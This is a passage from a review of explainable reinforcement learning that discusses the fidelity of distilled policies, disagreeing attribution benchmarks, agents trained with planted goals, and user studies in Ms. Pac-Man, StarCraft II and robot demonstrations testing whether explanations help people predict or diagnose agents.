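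If the states come from the original agent's ordinary play, rare situations hardly affect the score. Suppose a car meets a cyclist in one of every 1,000 recorded states, and a copy is wrong in all of those states but right in the rest. Its fidelity is 99.9%, but it is completely wrong about how the car responds to cyclists.

A copy that acts for itself can also drift into states the original rarely visits. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that closely matched a network's control of a pole on a cart when both received the same recorded states. The pole stayed nearly upright when the network was in control, but it swung back and forth between two angles, without falling, when the tree was in control.

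Researchers can reduce these errors during training. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) collects states from both the agent and its copy, as VIPER does, and *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) penalizes mistakes by how much return they lose. But a copy that earns the same return may still choose different actions, so using it as an explanation requires separate fidelity scores for rare and dangerous states. Even a copy that always chose the same actions might use different inputs, which was Rudin's objection to ProPublica's copy of COMPAS.

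For environments with discrete states, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) queries the agent itself rather than a copy. It searches outward from the current state to find the connected region in which the agent's action stays the same, and the smallest changes to the state that alter that action.

### A benchmark whose tests disagree

XRL-Bench compares seven attribution methods in six environments, though only five of the methods work on screen images. Two of its tests set features to zero and check how often the agent still picks the same action. Two others add small random changes to features and measure how much the agent's output changes. Changing the features that a method ranks as important should have a large effect, and changing the rest should have a small one. The table shows three methods on pole balancing.

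| Test | Better if | TabularSHAP | GradientSHAP | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action, important features set to zero | low | 0.134 | 0.268 | 0.602 |
| Same action, other features set to zero | high | 0.960 | 0.827 | 0.558 |
| Change in output, important features altered slightly | high | 0.452 | 0.655 | 0.503 |
| Change in output, other features altered slightly | low | 0.522 | 0.312 | 0.569 |

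TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed and used on the fighting bots, scores best of the seven methods on the first two tests. On the other tests, its "important" features affected the output less than the rest did. Xiong and colleagues blame the random changes, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. But setting features to zero has a problem too, because a pole angle of zero means the pole is upright, not that the angle is unknown. Nobody knows the right ranking for these agents, so the benchmark can't show which test to trust.

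### Agents with a planted answer

Researchers can get around this by building agents whose reasons they know, as Greydanus and colleagues did by planting hints in Atari screens.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three agents with different rewards in the open-world game Crafter. One reward emphasized finding diamonds, another emphasized collecting items, and the third penalized attacks on monsters. Language models then answered 41 questions about the agents. To score an answer, another language model turned it into five predictions of what the agent would do if the game state changed in certain ways. A program made the changes and ran the agent to check the predictions.

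A plain language model scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions made from its answers were correct. The best earlier approach reached 20%. The team's method, FAX, reached 46% by testing claims before giving an answer. For example, if a draft said that the agent made a stone pickaxe in order to gather iron, FAX could remove the iron from the game state and see whether the agent still made the pickaxe. Simply asking the language model to reconsider its draft gave 18%.

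FAX has an advantage here because it tests its claims with the same kind of edits that the benchmark uses for scoring. The predictions also differ between explanations, and Kim and colleagues note that a few simple claims may be easier to confirm than a broad account. They caution that 46% is not the share of true statements in an explanation.

An agent also does not necessarily learn to pursue the reward that researchers choose. The CoinRun agents learned to go to the end of the level, so the explanation "it wants the coin" would be wrong even though it matches the planted answer. Researchers who plant a reward or a shortcut therefore have to confirm by experiment that the agent relies on it before they use it to grade explanations.

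Rachum and colleagues have proposed a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would plant faults such as a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. An AI coding agent would use an explanation method to find and repair the fault, and the score would be how well the repaired reinforcement learning agent performs. A comparison run without an explanation method would show how much the coding agent can repair by itself. They have published the design but no results.

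### Evidence that would settle a claim

The right experiment depends on what the explanation claims. "The robot went up because of the pit" is false of the trained policy, since the robot still goes up when someone moves the pit. The pit may have caused the robot to learn to go up during training, but testing that requires filling in the pit and training the robot again.

To test a claim about which inputs an agent uses, researchers need to change those inputs in states that could occur, including the rare ones where people will rely on the explanation. Testing a claim about how the agent computes its action requires changing activations inside the network, as in the Sokoban experiments.

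The experiment must also distinguish the proposed explanation from other plausible ones. When Atrey and colleagues changed the score in Amidar, the agent played worse, which has at least two possible explanations. The agent may have memorized which moves go with which scores, or the unfamiliar numbers on the screen may have disrupted its network. Researchers could test this by showing the agent the score that normally appears at a different point on its route. If it then made the moves that belong to that point, this would be strong evidence that it had memorized them.

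## Whether explanations help people

An engineer with an accurate explanation of an agent may still be unable to predict its actions or diagnose its faults. Researchers disagree about which explanations help people with such tasks and how to measure that help. Some ask participants whether an explanation was clear or satisfying, while others give participants a task and count the correct answers. Many researchers do neither. Towers and colleagues point out that only 16 of the 74 papers surveyed by Milani and colleagues included a user study.

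### Naming the agent's goal

In 2025, Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation on the same task, which was to name the goal of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. Most earlier studies had asked people to predict an agent's next action. The team considers this too narrow, because training rewards an agent for its return over a whole episode. They trained four agents with different rewards:

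- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill, and 1 for each ghost the agent eats while a pill's effect lasts.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for each time step the agent stays alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 points for each time step the agent stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

The last goal is irrational by human standards. The team included it because someone debugging an agent must recognize behavior that makes no sense to a person.

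The 100 participants were members of the public in North America and the UK. For each question, they saw a position from the game with an explanation of the agent's behavior, and chose one of the four goals. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right |
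|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Future rewards | A chart and description of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 8 |
| SARFA | A saliency map for the next move | 22.5% | 5 |

With SARFA, about five in 100 people got at least three answers right, the same rate as expected from guessing. The order of the middle two is also uncertain. If they were equally helpful and all the answers were independent, a gap this large would still occur about 6% of the time.

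Only the replays beat guessing for every goal, though their accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The charts of future rewards worked well only for the goal of losing a life, where accuracy was 50.5%. The agent with that goal was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus signs. For the other three goals, accuracy with the charts averaged about 30%.

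Participants who saw only the next move identified the agent's goal most accurately when it was to survive, at 46.5%. However, across all goals, they answered "survive" 144 times in 400, or 36% of the time. Guessing "survive" at that rate would give about 36% accuracy when survival was the goal, so much of this result may come from a preference for the answer. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

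With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. The team attributes this to a difference between the parts of the screen that people consider important for a given goal and the parts that the network uses. The task also puts SARFA at a disadvantage, since its maps are meant to explain a single move. The result shows that people can't read goals from these maps, but the maps might still help people find out what affected a move.

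### Confident and wrong

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The next table combines the answers they marked "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Share of answers given with confidence | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 68% | 57% |
| Future rewards | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 55% | 28% |
| SARFA | 47% | 24% |

Confidence was a useful guide only for the replays, where more confident answers were generally more accurate. When people had seen only the next move and felt very confident, they were right 20.8% of the time, which is worse than chance.

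After each set of four questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they had understood the explanation. Replays averaged 3.56 and descriptions of the next move averaged 3.50, although people were almost twice as accurate with replays. The charts of future rewards came second for accuracy but last for rated understanding, at 3.01. Towers and colleagues conclude that ratings can't establish which explanations work, only which ones people like.

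The study has several limitations, most of which the team acknowledges. Each explanation had only four questions, so one mistake changes a person's score by 25 percentage points. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and there were no attention checks after the opening questions. The agents sometimes played badly for their own goals, which made those goals harder to recognize. The team presents the task as a simulation of debugging, but the participants were not developers. Someone who works with rewards every day might do much better with the charts.

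### Describing an agent and predicting it

Earlier studies had found that an explanation can help with one task and hinder another. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars that split the expected reward into six parts, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

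At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing what it did and why. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of concepts. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither. Across the groups, the reward bars had a significant effect, but the effect of the saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.09).

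The bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which predicted heavy losses from damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned to predict these losses during training, when it sometimes attacked friendly objects at random, and it kept predicting them after those attacks stopped. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

The explanations helped much less with predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and at three of them the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload. At every decision, the maps and bars together delayed people by more than the sum of their separate delays. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At four easy decisions, at least 75% of the people without any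 explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little.

Madumal and colleagues had more success with prediction. They divided 120 people into four groups of 30, showed them clips of an agent playing StarCraft II, and let three of the groups ask why it did or didn't take an action. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. In the percentages below, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer.

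| Explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 68% |
| Causal chain with extra detail | 63% |
| A sentence naming a variable the action is likely to increase | 56% |
| None | 53% |

The causal chains were significantly better than both the single sentence and no explanation, but the more detailed version was not. Participants did slightly worse when they had to combine several chains to predict something new.

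Since these explanations didn't depend on the agent's policy, participants may have predicted better only because they understood StarCraft better.

### Choosing which moments to show

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues asked whether the choice of moments people see matters more than the saliency maps added to them. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One played for points, one received rewards only for power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. The 133 participants saw clips of either critical moments selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS or random moments. Half of each group saw saliency maps laid over the clips.

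People who saw critical moments were significantly better at picking the objects that mattered most to each agent, and they were more satisfied. Without maps, they were also better at choosing which of two agents should play for them. Huber, Weitz and André (2021) report that this agrees with the earlier tests of HIGHLIGHTS, which had 40 and 48 participants.

The saliency maps made no significant difference on any task. They may have helped people who saw critical moments to write better descriptions of the agents' strategies, but this was only a trend. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. The researchers add that maps are harder to follow in a video than in a still picture.

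They also point out that researchers who study single decisions have to choose which decisions to show. Anderson's and Madumal's teams made that choice themselves, and it may have affected what participants learned as much as the explanations did.

### Why the results differ

Several of these studies tested saliency maps, and how much the maps helped depended on the task. They helped most when Greydanus and colleagues planted hint pixels in a Breakout agent's screen and asked non-experts what the agent relied on. After watching the agent without maps, 67.7% of participants named the ball, but after watching it again with maps, the same percentage named the hint pixels.

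| Study | Task | Result with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | Say what a faulty agent relies on | Most people found the planted hints |
| Anderson and colleagues | Describe how an agent decides | Slightly better, not significant |
| Huber and colleagues | Pick the important objects and the better agent | No significant difference |
| Towers and colleagues | Name an agent's goal | No better than guessing |

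The teams produced their maps in different ways, so the comparison isn't exact, but the pattern makes sense. To find the planted fault, a viewer only had to notice that a strange location was bright on the map. To name a goal, the viewer also has to work out what the agent will do with the information there, which the map doesn't show.

People can also succeed at some of these tasks without understanding the agent. They can predict an obvious move from the rules of the game, or recognize a goal from a minus sign. When the task is to choose the better agent, the answer may depend on what the user wants. One of the Pac-Man agents in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) learned to avoid ghosts. It scored less than half as many points as the agent that hunted them, but survived about nine times as long.

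The effect of expertise is less clear. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between people's predictions and their experience with StarCraft II, perhaps because the experiment used an unusual version of the game. In the goal-naming study, prior knowledge of AI and the game, age, gender and education together accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. Neither study included anyone like the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's puzzles, or a developer trying to repair their own agent, so the results can't show how useful the same explanations would be to experts.

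### Measuring performance or asking for opinions

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Balint Gyevnar and Mark Towers, who also led the goal-naming study, argue for testing what people do with an explanation. They object that people's ratings of an explanation depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. They say researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing it with its intended users and for its intended purpose.

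For debugging, they suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, its overall goal or its next sub-goal, or to find a change to the state that would make it act differently. For teams of people and agents, they suggest measuring how well the team performs and how often its members get in each other's way. In their example, a person controls a farmer and an agent controls a soldier who protects the farmer from skeletons. If the soldier explains that it is about to cross a bridge to meet an attacker, the farmer can move closer and keep farming, and the team's score should rise.

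Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge that these tests have drawbacks too. Researchers can't test an explanation by asking people to predict the agent's next action if the explanation mentions that action. Gyevnar and Towers also know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label sub-goals by hand. The time people take is easy to record but very noisy.

The word "objective" can cause confusion because researchers use it in two senses. Gyevnar and Towers apply it to measures of what people do, as opposed to what they report. Xiong and colleagues, like Qing and colleagues, apply it to measures that involve no people, such as fidelity or the agent's rewards. An explanation can therefore pass an "objective" evaluation in the second sense before anyone has tried to use it.

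The argument for also collecting opinions is that people have to be willing to use an explanation. A car's explanations won't improve a driver's predictions if the driver finds them irritating and switches them off. Gyevnar and Towers accept this and recommend asking for opinions alongside a test of performance, partly to find out whether people's confidence is justified.

Trust is harder to interpret, because more of it isn't always better. In the StarCraft study, explanations had no significant effect on trust, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If so, an explanation that raised trust would have misled people. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring trust through which agent people picked to play for them, then checking whether it was the one that scored more.

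People's opinions of explanations sometimes agree with how well they perform using them. Boggess and colleagues ran two studies of their explanations for teams of robots. In the first, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with a baseline. Participants learned their scores before giving ratings, yet they rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, so ratings alone would have suggested that the summaries hardly helped. In the second study, which had 21 people and tested answers to specific questions instead of summaries, both accuracy and all seven ratings improved.

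### Explanations that help people teach

An explanation can also help a person correct the agent. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied robots that learn from demonstrations what people want. Suppose someone shows a robot three times how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The cup's tilt is 1, 2 and 1 degrees, but its distance from the laptop is 10, 40 and 25 centimeters. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether the person doesn't care about the distance or was too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

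The team's program measures how much each feature varies, then compares this with how much the feature typically varies when a policy tries to control it and when a policy doesn't. It then picks the features the person most likely neglected and names them in a sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The person gives further demonstrations with this in mind. In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such explanations than without guidance or after just watching the robot.

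These sentences describe a gap in what the robot has learned, which is a narrower task than explaining why it acted. But the study measures help by whether the robot gets closer to what the person wants, so the result doesn't depend on people's opinions or on a quiz.

### A study that could settle the dispute

A decisive study would test the people whom explanations are meant to help. Developers would find and repair a planted fault, and operators would decide when to take over from an agent. The researchers would measure the return of the repaired agent, or of the operator and agent together, in situations that the explanations hadn't covered. They would also record participants' confidence and ratings to see whether these predict the return.

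Each participant would receive one randomly chosen kind of explanation, so that what they learned from one kind could not affect their results with another. They would also need practice and more than four questions. In a Pac-Man study in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for instance, participants worked through an example of each kind of explanation before answering ten questions about it.

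The choice of comparison groups matters just as much. Gyevnar and Towers recommend one group that receives no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action, and another that receives genuine-looking explanations from a different agent. If the second group did as well as people given the right explanations, the benefit couldn't have come from information about the agent. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes a simpler version of this check, in which participants judged whether saliency maps matched the clip of Pac-Man they had just watched.

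If one kind of explanation scored highest for both developers and operators, researchers could recommend it generally. If the best kind changed with the task, as the results for saliency maps suggest it would, a claim that an explanation "helps people" would mean little unless it specified the people and the task. If ratings predicted the scores within every group, researchers could use surveys instead of longer experiments.
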